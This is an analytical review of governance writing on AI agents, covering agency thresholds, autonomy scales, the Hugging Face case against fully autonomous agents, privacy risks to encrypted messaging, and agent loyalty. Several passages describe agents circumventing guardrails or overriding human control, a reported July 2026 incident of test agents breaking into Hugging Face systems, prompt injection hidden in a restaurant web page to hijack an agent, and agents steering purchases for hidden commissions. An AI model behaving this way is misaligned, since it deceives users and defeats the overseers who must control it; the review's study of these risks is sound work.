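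Chan and colleagues' most distinctive proposal is a threshold of agency above which a system could be forbidden in sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Nobody could have applied such a rule in 2023, because the four characteristics of agency have no units or weights. A regulator could not say whether a system that plans months ahead but needs approval for every step is more agentic than one that acts freely for five minutes. Chan and colleagues call for metrics of agency but supply none. A company might also get under the threshold by adding a nominal approval step, and the RealPage case suggests that such a step could change little in practice.

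*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for restricting agency in the systems themselves, for instance by limiting what they can affect or eliminating their pursuit of goals. The 2023 threshold would have let developers build highly agentic systems and controlled only where people could use them.

### The dispute over the word "agency"

Some critics object that calling software an agent excuses the people behind it. Chan and colleagues cite Leufer (2020), who describes AI agency as a myth that masks human agency and responsibility. They share his worries but argue against deciding in advance that software can't have agency, because then we will not notice when we are giving up our own to it.

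Their main reply is that agency and responsibility are separate. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone, and a company could similarly be held responsible for what its software agent does. The authors also want to look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems.

This reply shows that a person can consistently call software an agent and blame the company for what it does. Whether people who hear the word "agent" will still blame the company is a psychological question, and the paper offers some evidence on it. Respondents to a survey about fictional robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible, not the robots. In another study, people in emergencies followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they trusted its designers. Both findings concern the public's reactions,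 which a company that wants to escape blame will try to influence.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds human-like language in official definitions too, including those of the European Commission and the New South Wales government. It singles out a European regulator's warning that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", which makes the software sound like a person making decisions.

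Some later writers defend the word much as Chan and colleagues did. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses words such as "want" only to describe behaviour, without implying that an AI feels anything. Similarly, the 2023 definition of goal-directedness requires only that a system act *as if* it had an objective.

Others do treat the software as answerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes finding ways to hold an AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable, because some autonomous systems may have no identifiable owner. Chan and colleagues reject any such shift of moral responsibility. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) agrees with them, arguing that accountability is meant to maintain or improve society and that only humans are suitable for the role. The personhood paper argues openly for the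 shift that Leufer's readers might fear, rather than slipping into it through careless wording.

The word "agency" has remained in use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adopts it as a technical term for persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its own course of action.

### Is more agency inevitable?

Another objection is that the paper treats AI progress as inevitable and as the force that determines how society develops, a view known as technological determinism. If more agentic systems were coming whatever anyone did, their developers could hardly be blamed for them, and regulation would have little point.

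Parts of the paper are open to this charge. The paper lists profit, military rivalry, scientific prestige and weak regulation as reasons to expect more agency, and says agency may also emerge from general improvements in a model even if nobody sets out to build it. It predicts that companies will overcome the remaining barriers or ignore them "in the pressure to deploy".

They reply that a person can campaign to ban some uses of agentic AI while also studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails. They admit that such research might make the technology seem inevitable, but they think careful framing can largely avoid this. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that, arguing that research on responsible AI may inadvertently assume that AI systems work or are inevitable, and so fail to ask whether a technical solution is justified at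 all.

Still, most of the pressures on the list are human motives and policies, which people can change. Rent-setting software spread for years because it was profitable, and then the governors of California and New York signed laws to restrict it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The paper is better read as a forecast of what will happen if the incentives don't change.

### How the forecasts have fared

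Chan and colleagues said that trends and analogies, rather than any experiment or measurement of their own, raised their "subjective likelihood" of increasingly agentic systems. One trend was in games. Before 2013, reinforcement learning worked mainly in a few simple settings, but by early 2023 reinforcement learning systems could collect diamonds in Minecraft and play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. Another trend was in products, which ranged from Google's automated control of data-centre cooling to AutoGPT, a program that chained GPT-4 calls to carry out a task on someone's computer.

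The paper's forecast was fairly modest. It predicted that training larger models on more data would probably produce systems "appreciably more agentic" than existing ones, even without a major technical breakthrough. It did not claim that systems much more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon, and it acknowledged that earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic.

Progress has been much faster than that wording suggests. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the measure uses 228 tasks, and that a task's length is the time a professional engineer needs to do it. According to METR figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days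 since 2023, which is nearly a sevenfold increase each year. The same paper uses an estimate that only 54% of this growth comes from scale, meaning more computing power, and 46% from better algorithms.

The measure covers only software tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questions how useful it is. A model that can finish a day-long programming job is not necessarily good at planning a day of other work. But the trend is steep enough that Chan and colleagues were clearly right about the direction.

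They were also right about deployment. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems to include. They found 67, about half of them deployed in the second half of 2024. That probably overstates the acceleration, because they listed only systems available in 2024 and would have missed any that had already disappeared. In the later index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 of the 30 agents had been released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. Directness of impact had also increased. Users of two of the five browser agents could not easily step in between giving an instruction and getting the result. Some business agents start work when an email arrives and complete the task with no human involved.

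Neither index is fully independent of the 2023 paper. Casper and colleagues borrowed its idea of what an agent is, and Yawen Duan worked on both the paper and the later index. This overlap affects which products the indexes included, but not the release dates. Staufer and colleagues made long-term planning part of a broader criterion called "goal complexity". They drew partly on *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which argues that the complexity of an agent's goals matters more than how long they take.

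The prediction that companies would deploy agents despite known problems has more mixed support. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Eight of the agents had known security incidents or reported concerns. But companies may run tests they don't publish, so the missing entries show only that outsiders often cannot check what testing was done.

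None of these sources can test the forecast of collective disempowerment. A count of products doesn't show whether a society is losing its capacity to govern itself, and Chan and colleagues did not say what signs to look for or when to expect them. Rent-setting software was in use for about 17 years before the first class-action lawsuits over it, even though renters had a monthly bill to compare.

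## The Hugging Face case against fully autonomous agents

Chan and colleagues proposed a threshold of agency without a way to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues proposed one that looks easier to identify. They rank systems by how much of a program's operation an AI model controls, and they argue that nobody should develop the highest-ranked kind, agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". This goes further than the developers' documents, which mostly discuss how to run agents safely and seldom discuss which agents not to build.

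Mitchell and colleagues write mainly of "autonomy", whereas Chan and colleagues had defended the word "agency". Philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and reasons, and nobody has established that AI systems have any. Mitchell and colleagues infer that philosophy offers no benefit of agency to weigh against the risks. This point matters little to the argument, because an agent that books a flight is just as useful to the traveller whether or not it has desires.

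### Five levels of control

The scale runs from zero stars to four:

| Stars | Name | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| 1 | Router | When each function runs | How each function works |
| 2 | Tool call | How functions run, including the choice of tool and its inputs | What the functions do |
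| 3 | Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it creates and runs new code | Nothing |

Suppose an online shop adds a language model to its customer-service software. At zero stars, the model drafts a reply and the program displays it. As a router, the model sends each complaint to either a refund process or a repair process, both written by a programmer. With tool calls, it can choose which database to search and what order number to enter. A multi-step agent looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund and continues until it decides the case is closed. At all these levels, the shop's programmers have supplied every function. A fully autonomous agent could write and run a new one, such as a program that searches all past orders for the same fault.

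In the same authors' January 2025 post on Hugging Face, the developer still "defines high-level functions" even at four stars, but the last row of the February paper's table puts only the system in control. The example code beside that entry still starts from a user's request, so a person chooses the work and "in control" must refer to how it gets done. The paper also drops the post's phrase about agents that "develop relevant goals", which makes it clearer that its objection doesn't depend on agents setting their own goals.

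A system's star rating is little guide to what it can access. A two-star program with access to a bank account could send money to the wrong person, while a four-star agent on an isolated test machine might only waste electricity. Mitchell and colleagues list where an agent can operate and how varied its tasks are as features that differ between agents, but neither affects the star rating. Chan and colleagues had seen the same problem with factory robots.

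### Fourteen values

The authors collected marketing, surveys, news and research, picked out the recurring claims about what agents are good for, and settled on 14 values that the literature linked to some benefit or risk. The method section doesn't give the number of statements or a rule for settling disagreements, so another team could sort the same material differently. The authors call the result a starting point for ethical deliberation.

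The Hugging Face paper identifies three patterns in how autonomy affects the values it examines. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, such as a language model's fluent but false statements. Autonomy amplifies other risks. For some values, it increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. A value can show more than one pattern. For example, the model's errors reduce accuracy at every level, and they do more damage as autonomy increases.

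In the main text, risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. It may or may not rise for assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. The appendix instead puts equity among the values whose risks rise and humanlikeness among those whose risks may or may not. The list includes neither accountability nor a society's capacity to govern itself, which is Chan and colleagues' broadest concern.

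**Accuracy.** In a simple processor, a wrong answer appears on a screen, where someone may catch it. Once the model chooses tools, the same mistake can lead it to choose the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent, later steps build on the error. OpenAI's white paper described this compounding. At the highest level of autonomy, the appendix describes agents acting on "entirely fictional scenarios" with no possibility of verification or correction. That claim is too strong, because people can often check code, even when a model wrote it, by reading it or running it on cases where they know the right answer.

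The appendix also makes the bottom of the scale look too safe by describing simple processors as completely predictable. A simple processor here is a program that prints a language model's response, and the main text calls such models highly inconsistent. The contrast between the two ends of the scale is therefore partly due to exaggeration at both.

**Safety.** Individually harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. An agent that operates a computer through its ordinary screen and mouse can also delete files, impersonate its user on social media or spend money from a stored card without triggering an alarm, because its actions look like the user's. The authors also worry that an agent might devise a way around a guardrail, or that a badly worded guardrail might create new problems. They consider this most serious where the guardrail protects lives, as with an autonomous surgeon or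 a missile system. Autonomy can also improve safety, since a robot can dispose of a bomb or remove poison without endangering a person.

**Security** is the clearest reason in the analysis for treating four stars as a special case. At the first four levels, the developer controls what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code might open a breach the developer didn't foresee. Lower levels are still vulnerable to hijacking, and the authors describe how one such attack could spread. An attacker gets an agent to hand over confidential information, uses it to damage the victim's reputation or finances, and also uses it to find more people to attack.

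**Privacy.** An agent is more useful when it knows where its user is going and whom the user is meeting, so people have a reason to share this information. The risk extends to people who never consented. An agent with access to phone conversations and a social media account could publish intimate details about the person on the other end of the call. The authors also acknowledge a possible privacy benefit, since an agent might keep a task confidential from everyone except the company that provides it.

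**Trust.** The authors found no claims in recent writing about how agents benefit or harm trust, only advice to build trustworthy systems. They treat trust mainly as something that makes other failures worse, since people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right. If so, making an agent more accurate may reduce the number of mistakes but make each remaining one harder to catch. The paper reports no experiments on how large this effect is or whether it ever cancels the benefit of fewer mistakes.

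**Assistiveness** may benefit from more autonomy. The authors imagine an agent that helps a blind person navigate a busy staircase. It would be of little use if it had to wait for instructions at every step. But a company could also replace employees with agents, and the authors expect the resulting job losses to widen the divide between the people who build the technology and those whose data went into it, often without consent. They are less sure about sustainability. Agents might help forecast wildfires and floods, though the models behind them consume water and cause carbon emissions.

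This method works reasonably well for finding risks, because marketing material shows what companies want agents to do and news reports show some of what has gone wrong. It is much weaker for measuring them. An upward arrow for privacy doesn't show the probability of a breach, the number of people affected, or whether most of the increase comes at the third star or the fourth.

### From rising risk to a ban

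The case for leaving fully autonomous agents unbuilt has four premises:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people cede to it.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to people.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, whereas semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

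The conclusion is that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since the levels describe who controls what. The second is plausible as a general tendency, because removing checks lets more mistakes through, but it has exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that mood, hunger, lack of sleep and prejudice make people inconsistent. Removing a person could therefore reduce the risk when that person is the least reliable part of a process.

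Even if the first two premises had no exceptions, they would not justify a ban. Suppose the benefit and expected harm of building an agent are measured on a common scale. If a three-star agent has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 4, and a four-star agent has 18 and 9, the expected harm more than doubles but the net benefit rises from 6 to 9. If the four-star agent's expected harm were 15 instead, its net benefit would be only 3, and the three-star agent would be the better choice. The value analysis uses arrows rather than quantities, so readers cannot use it to distinguish between these two cases.

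Governments respond to the rising risk of faster driving with speed limits rather than a ban on driving. A ban makes more sense when the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, when nobody can identify the safe cases in advance, or when limits would not work. The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which is meant to supply such a reason.

The argument shifts, though, from people *ceding* control, which they can often reverse by withdrawing a permission, to an agent *overriding* it, perhaps against everyone's wishes. The first three levels above zero describe how much control people cede. An agent at the fourth might still keep within every limit its user sets, so reaching that level does not in itself mean overriding control. The argument therefore needs a further claim, that freedom to write code makes escape from human limits likely enough to worry about.

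They take the possibility seriously because a developer can't inspect code that doesn't exist yet. But the developer can still restrict what any code can do. A program can't send data over the internet from a computer with no network connection, whoever wrote the program. The premise is convincing for an unconfined agent, but for a confined one it depends on how well the confinement works. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own systems, which is a reason to distrust particular barriers and to demand stronger ones before a developer tests a very capable agent.

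According to the appendix, the interaction risks of multi-step (three-star) agents are already "impossible to predict or prevent", and long chains of steps make validation impossible. If that is right, it is odd to recommend three-star agents as the safer alternative. If it is exaggerated, the similar language about four-star agents may be too. The paper could avoid this problem by basing the ban on the developer's loss of control over code, but then most of its 14 values would have little to do with where it draws the line.

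The fourth premise, that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which credits them with complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. The authors may mean that the harms outweigh these benefits, or that a multi-step agent could achieve nearly as much. Either claim would need a comparison on actual tasks, particularly in software, where writing and running new code is most of the job.

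"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" makes more moderate recommendations than its title suggests. It recommends that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find methods of verifying that an agent stays within its intended limits. It names no regulator or penalty, so it seems to call for restraint by developers more than for a particular law. OpenAI's white paper had also recommended restricting an agent's actions and keeping it interruptible. The two papers differ mainly on whether safeguards are enough to make the most autonomous agents acceptable.

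Mitchell made a similar argument in *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, a podcast episode from the Institute for Security and Technology. She said she wanted to change the "focus of attention" and see more innovation in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches, because progress in those areas had not kept up with agents. This position does not rule out building a four-star agent.

An opinion piece in Undark (2026) proposes limiting agents without banning them, using an "authority envelope" that specifies what an agent may do, to whom, where, with what data and under what constraints. Permission to "use email" would be too vague. An envelope would allow certain kinds of message to particular recipients for stated purposes, and list the conditions under which the agent must stop or consult its owner. This approach suits routine office work, where somebody can list the permitted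 actions beforehand, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose job is to invent a new method.

### Which agents write code "beyond predefined constraints"?

The paper defines full autonomy in two ways. In the table of levels, a fully autonomous agent creates and executes new code. In the introduction, it writes and executes its own code *beyond predefined constraints*. If a sandbox or a permission rule counts as a constraint, the second definition covers far fewer systems.

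By the table's wording, widely sold products have already reached the top level. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, addyo's newsletter post about software engineering, discusses Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside sandboxes, background sessions and agents that approve other agents' work. In this account, engineers lower an agent's autonomy to limit risk and keep actions reversible, and raise it for well-defined jobs. They ask what level a task deserves and what checks would justify it. Under this approach, limits on autonomy vary with the task, and an engineer can change them several times a day.

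The January post on Hugging Face suggests an intermediate reading. It objects to agents that write code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". If "code options" means a fixed menu of functions, nearly every coding agent goes beyond it, because coding agents are meant to write new code. The post also claims that such agents would be able to override all human control. The February paper says more cautiously that complete freedom to create and execute code "enables the potential" to override it.

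On the narrowest reading, an agent is fully autonomous only if its code runs without any boundary. An agent in a well-built sandbox would not qualify, so Hugging Face could distribute smolagents for use in sandboxes without contradicting its own researchers. An engineer who let an agent run any command on her own laptop, with network access and no approval step, would come close to creating a fully autonomous agent. But the ban would then apply more to a careless way of using agents than to a type of agent, and whether it covered a given piece of software could depend on who had installed it.

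On the broad reading, the proposal is radical because it would rule out products that many programmers use, and the paper's evidence is too thin to support that. The narrow reading is much easier to defend and would restrict much less. The call for methods to verify that agents "remain within intended operating parameters" fits the narrow reading better, since an agent verified to stay within its limits would not be acting beyond them.

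### The nuclear false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues close by citing a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. Computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The paper's date for the false alarm is doubtful, because the footnote cites a UPI news agency article about a 1979 scare at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks. American warning computers produced serious false alarms in 1979 and in the year the paper gives, so the authors may have the right year and the wrong source, or they may have merged two incidents. The mistake does not affect the lesson they draw.

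A larger problem is that the example does not involve an AI agent. By the paper's definition, an agent makes plans. The warning computers made no plans and took no military action. They displayed a false report to people, who then followed emergency procedures. The system would sit near the bottom of the five-level scale, if it belongs there at all.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, told the Carnegie Council (2021) that an automated system follows clearly defined rules, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below a set temperature. She added that automation and autonomy have no crisp boundary and differ in their degrees of freedom. By that test, too, a computer that reports incoming missiles is much closer to automated than to autonomous.

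The incident does support the narrower lesson that somebody should check a machine's output before acting on it when a mistake would be disastrous. The check was possible because the people on duty could compare one warning system with another. Without that independent evidence, they would have had only the false report to go on.

Other military cases show that having a person present is not enough. The Stanley Center, a US peace and security organisation, credits the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov with averting nuclear war by doubting a missile warning. It contrasts him with the operators of Patriot missile batteries and of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Those operators trusted complex automated systems too much, and people died in unintended attacks. In all of these cases a person was in a position to refuse, but they differed in whether that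 person was willing to question the machine and prepared to do it well. A rule against full autonomy would keep a person in that position but would not ensure this willingness or preparation.

### The opposing views the authors answer

One of the two alternatives Mitchell and colleagues discuss is to describe agents without levels of autonomy, as most marketing and scholarship did at the time. They reply that this has confused people about what agents are, and that distinguishing full autonomy lets critics say exactly what they object to. The reply is fair, but the difference between their two definitions leaves some of the confusion in place.

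Others think fully autonomous AI would be worth building, in the hope that it would teach us more about human intelligence or counteract human error and irrationality. The paper cites a newspaper interview with Alex Garland, the director of the science-fiction film *Ex Machina*, for both hopes. It also discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most things a person can. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that a true AGI would be fully autonomous. If so, a ban on fully autonomous AI would also forbid AGI, which several companies are trying to build and which its proponents expect to help with climate change, hunger and economic growth.

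The authors answer that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. This restates their position but doesn't address Totschnig's claim. If AGI must be fully autonomous, "AGI with human control" is a contradiction, and the authors would have to say that the world should do without AGI. If AGI can be less than fully autonomous, much of the conflict disappears. They might reasonably reply that Totschnig means a different kind of autonomy from the freedom to write code, but they don't say so.

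The paper does not answer two more practical objections. One is that a good sandbox would preserve most of the benefits of a code-writing agent and remove much of the danger. The other is that careful developers might comply with a ban while careless or hostile ones ignored it, leaving the careful ones with less experience of the systems they would have to defend against. Neither objection is decisive, because sandboxes fail and fewer people building dangerous agents could still mean fewer accidents. But a reader deciding between a ban and strict limits would need to know how the authors weigh them.

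### Other ways to draw the line

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Kevin Feng and his co-authors, also defines five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant answers the agent's questions while the agent takes the lead. An approver decides only the cases the agent brings forward, and an observer watches.

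The two scales can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. A coding agent that writes new programs but asks permission before running each one gets four stars in Hugging Face's table, because it writes and runs new code. Feng's scale puts it one level below the top because its user is an approver. An agent that handles refunds by choosing among five fixed functions, with no employee involved in any case, gets at most three stars. But it is at the highest level on Feng's scale, because anyone supervising it is only an observer.

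The two scales measure different things. The stars roughly indicate what an agent could do if nobody intervened, and the user's roles describe how much opportunity anyone has to intervene. People can lose day-to-day control over decisions without any new code, as with the refund agent, and a user can retain a veto over a very flexible system, as with the coding agent.

Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A company could put a very capable model in a product that leaves the user as operator. Limits therefore seem more natural than a ban, because a regulator could require a particular user role for a particular use. The essay cites Mitchell and colleagues' position as evidence of how serious the concerns have become. *Levels of Autonomy* (2025), the essay's preprint, suggests "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents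 behave alone and in groups.

However, companies could abuse a scale based on roles. A company could call its customers approvers while sending them so many requests that they agree to everything. The RealPage case suggested that a right to reject may change little in practice. A certificate would therefore have to consider what users actually do, as well as which options the product gives them.

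*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (July 2025) has nearly the same title as the Hugging Face paper but objects to something different. It divides autonomous AI into three levels, the highest being systems that can develop their own objectives. It offers 12 arguments for its position, replies to six counterarguments, and presents 15 pieces of evidence about AI risks. Its references include work from the older dispute over autonomous weapons, such as Erich Riesen's moral case for them.

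This definition roughly matches OpenAI's sense of "fully autonomous", so a coding agent that keeps to its user's goal again falls outside it. An agent that chose its own objectives but could act only through a few functions supplied by its developer would meet the July definition but not reach the top of Hugging Face's table. A law that banned "fully autonomous agents" without defining them could therefore apply to a popular programming tool, a system that few companies would say they are building, or both.

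## Reports by civil-society groups and policy institutes, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, civil-society groups and policy institutes examined risks that arise even when an agent has little freedom. Such an agent can still do harm if it can read everything on a phone, if its supplier profits from steering the user, or if it meets other agents that follow different rules. Chan and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, judge an agent mainly by how much freedom it has. The groups' and institutes' evidence is uneven. It includes talks by the leaders of a messaging service, a legal analysis of invented cases, some experiments, and interviews mostly with technology company staff.

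### One agent, many apps

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so neither Signal nor anyone tapping the connection can read it. Phones also protect messages by keeping apps separate, so a shopping app, for instance, cannot normally open its user's messages.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange dinner with a friend. The agent reads their chat to learn which evenings suit and what the friend can't eat, checks the calendar, finds a restaurant online and pays the deposit with a stored card. The chat's encryption still works as designed, but it doesn't keep the messages from the agent, which reads them after the phone has decrypted them. The separation between apps doesn't help either, because the agent has access to all of them.

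The agent now has the chat, the calendar and the card details together in its context window, the text that the model works from. If the model runs on a company's servers, that text leaves the phone. An attacker who hides instructions in a restaurant's web page could hijack the agent and get everything at once, instead of having to attack each app separately, and the friend would lose privacy as well as the user.

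Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, has repeatedly warned about this. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), she extended the warning to anyone who builds apps for phones or computers. According to Bloomberg's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), she told an interviewer in Davos that an agent with root access, the highest level of permission on a device, "can be hijacked".

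Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Hamburg in December 2025, objected most to agents that companies build into the operating system. An operating system used to be a fairly neutral manager of a computer's resources. With an agent inside, they argued, it pursues goals controlled by the company that made it. Their example was Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a visual record of what a user does. LeVasseur (2026), writing for Internet Safety Labs, endorsed the talk and added that surveillance in the hardware can cover everybody who uses a device and everything they do on it. Signal can decline to put an agent in its own app, but it would struggle to keep out an operating-system agent that reads the screen.

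The talk explains how the harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. There is some evidence that people connect agents to private messages. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found exposed installations of Clawdbot, an open-source agent, with direct links to encrypted messaging apps. However, Clawdbot is not part of an operating system, so the finding supports the general warning about access better than the specific one about Microsoft and its rivals. Signal's leaders also have a stake in the matter, because their organisation offers private messaging.

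Signal's leaders asked the industry to hold back until it could reduce the threats, according to FeedBagel's *Signal Leadership Warns of Security and Privacy Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. Developers have given a partial answer. In *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, Mohanty (2026) reports the views of staff at several AI companies. Some researchers at leading developers told him that agents work best with wide access, and that existing consent methods don't suit long chains of actions. An employee of one developer favoured simple choices such as "allow once", "always allow" and "always deny".

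Such buttons would give the user more control but wouldn't protect the friend. They also treat each permission separately, when much of the danger comes from combining them. Advice from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, suggests a more promising approach, in which an agent's authority expires with its purpose. A mortgage-finding task, for example, would end once the customer has a mortgage. The dinner agent would lose access to the chat after it booked the table. An attacker could still strike while the agent was working, but the opportunity would last minutes instead of months.

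### Dependence on one assistant

An AI agent may serve somebody other than its user even if nobody has hijacked it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank on AI and data, studied this as part of a project on AI assistants. In *How can (A)I help?*, the institute set out to combine a literature review, legal analysis, expert interviews and research with members of the public. It produced the legal analysis with the law firm AWO and published it at the start of December 2025.

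Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes how assistants can become gatekeepers without deceiving anyone. At first, a user might check an assistant's suggestions against other sources. Because most of the suggestions are good, checking starts to feel like a waste of time and the user stops. The assistant then largely determines which products, news and ideas the user sees. If its supplier later changes how it ranks them, the user has nothing to compare the new ranking with.

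Mohanty also points out that switching suppliers gets harder as an agent learns about its user, because the agent becomes more useful and the customer may have to start again with a new one. He wants users to have a legal right to take what the agent has learned about them to another supplier.

*Who Do AI Agents Work For?* presents a report by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. One of its examples is an agent that buys airline tickets. The cheapest suitable fare might be $180, while another airline charges $210 but pays the agent's supplier a $15 commission. If the agent offers the $210 ticket alongside two more expensive ones, the traveller pays $30 too much and may still feel well served. The agent may also have better information than the airline about how much the traveller would pay, which is valuable to a company that uses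 personal data to set individual prices, a practice called surveillance pricing.

Hubbard separates this problem from AI alignment. An agent that favours the commission might be doing what its supplier intended, so better training might not help the traveller. Shavit and colleagues' term "user-alignment" fits better, since the agent is failing to pursue the user's goal. But their white paper treats such failures mostly as something all parties want to prevent, whereas in this example one party profits from the failure.

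Hubbard's remedies include audits, stronger protection from surveillance, competition between suppliers, and a legal duty of loyalty for AI agents that do the work of human agents such as lawyers. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would put a similar duty on the company that trains the model and the company that runs the agent. The consumer group Consumer Reports has the same worry about loyalty, and asks in *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* whether shopping agents will serve customers or become "sophisticated sales funnels". But Consumer Reports has an interest of its own in the technology, since it presents two shopping-agent prototypes it developed in *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce*.

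None of these groups documents a case in which an agent steered a purchase for a hidden commission, and Hubbard poses the airline example as a question. They base their concern on how other internet middlemen have made money and on how much agents might come to buy. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases. At that volume, even a slight bias in their rankings would move a lot of money, and each customer's loss could be too small to notice.

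### Does existing law cover it?

Hidden commissions and laws against misleading customers both long predate AI. Smakman infers from the lack of a timetable for a UK AI bill that the government thinks existing rules cover AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO tested whether they do, using four hypothetical cases. A wellbeing assistant misses signs that its user's mental health is getting worse. A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that don't serve its user's financial interests. A legal assistant gives a person on legal aid bad advice about housing or benefits. An AI companion gradually pushes its user towards more intolerant politics.

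The analysis found serious gaps in all four cases. Some protections apply only above a threshold. A wellbeing app, for example, probably escapes the rules on medical devices if its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case, which they might need as evidence. A person who relies on an assistant is also less likely to notice the harm, and may then have a weaker claim because they failed to limit it. According to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025), the study concluded that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" from such harms.

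That conclusion covers more than agents. The study's definition of an assistant, quoted in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, requires fluid conversation, a high degree of personalisation and a human-like role, but not the ability to act. Only the personal assistant clearly acts on its user's behalf, while the other three mostly talk or draft. The cases are hypothetical, so they identify obstacles to a claim but don't measure how many people have lost one. The institute called on policymakers to act urgently but deferred its concrete recommendations.

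Others doubt that agents need separate rules. Firms told the DRCF that regulators should look at what a system does rather than whether it counts as "agentic". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. If they are right, regulators will have time to adapt existing rules. This approach suits the airline example, because a rule requiring travel sellers to disclose commissions could apply equally to a website, a person and an agent.

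Consumer law is less suited to AI companions. A customer who overpays can point to a loss, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis found no clear remedy for emotional harm or for a gradual shift in somebody's opinions. A parliamentary inquiry has since backed the institute's broader complaint. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, called the law on AI in general "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

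### Agents that are safe alone

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates with a driving experiment that two agents can each behave well and still cause an accident together. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on US conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while models without the special training failed only twice. Testing either specialised model alone, by the rules of its own country, would have revealed little wrong with it.

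The experimenters created the clash by teaching the models opposite rules, and they used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. The 77.5% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often real agents will clash, but the experiment does show what separate tests can miss.

The report came from the Cooperative AI Foundation and has 44 authors, led by Lewis Hammond. The second author is Alan Chan, who also led the 2023 paper on agentic systems. Several others worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, so the report is only partly an outside account. It combines earlier research, real events and new experiments, and classifies the failures of groups of agents according to the agents' goals.

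The ambulance case is an example of **miscoordination**, in which agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. The authors expect better communication to solve much of this, but problems may remain when agents have no time to communicate or don't realise they need to agree.

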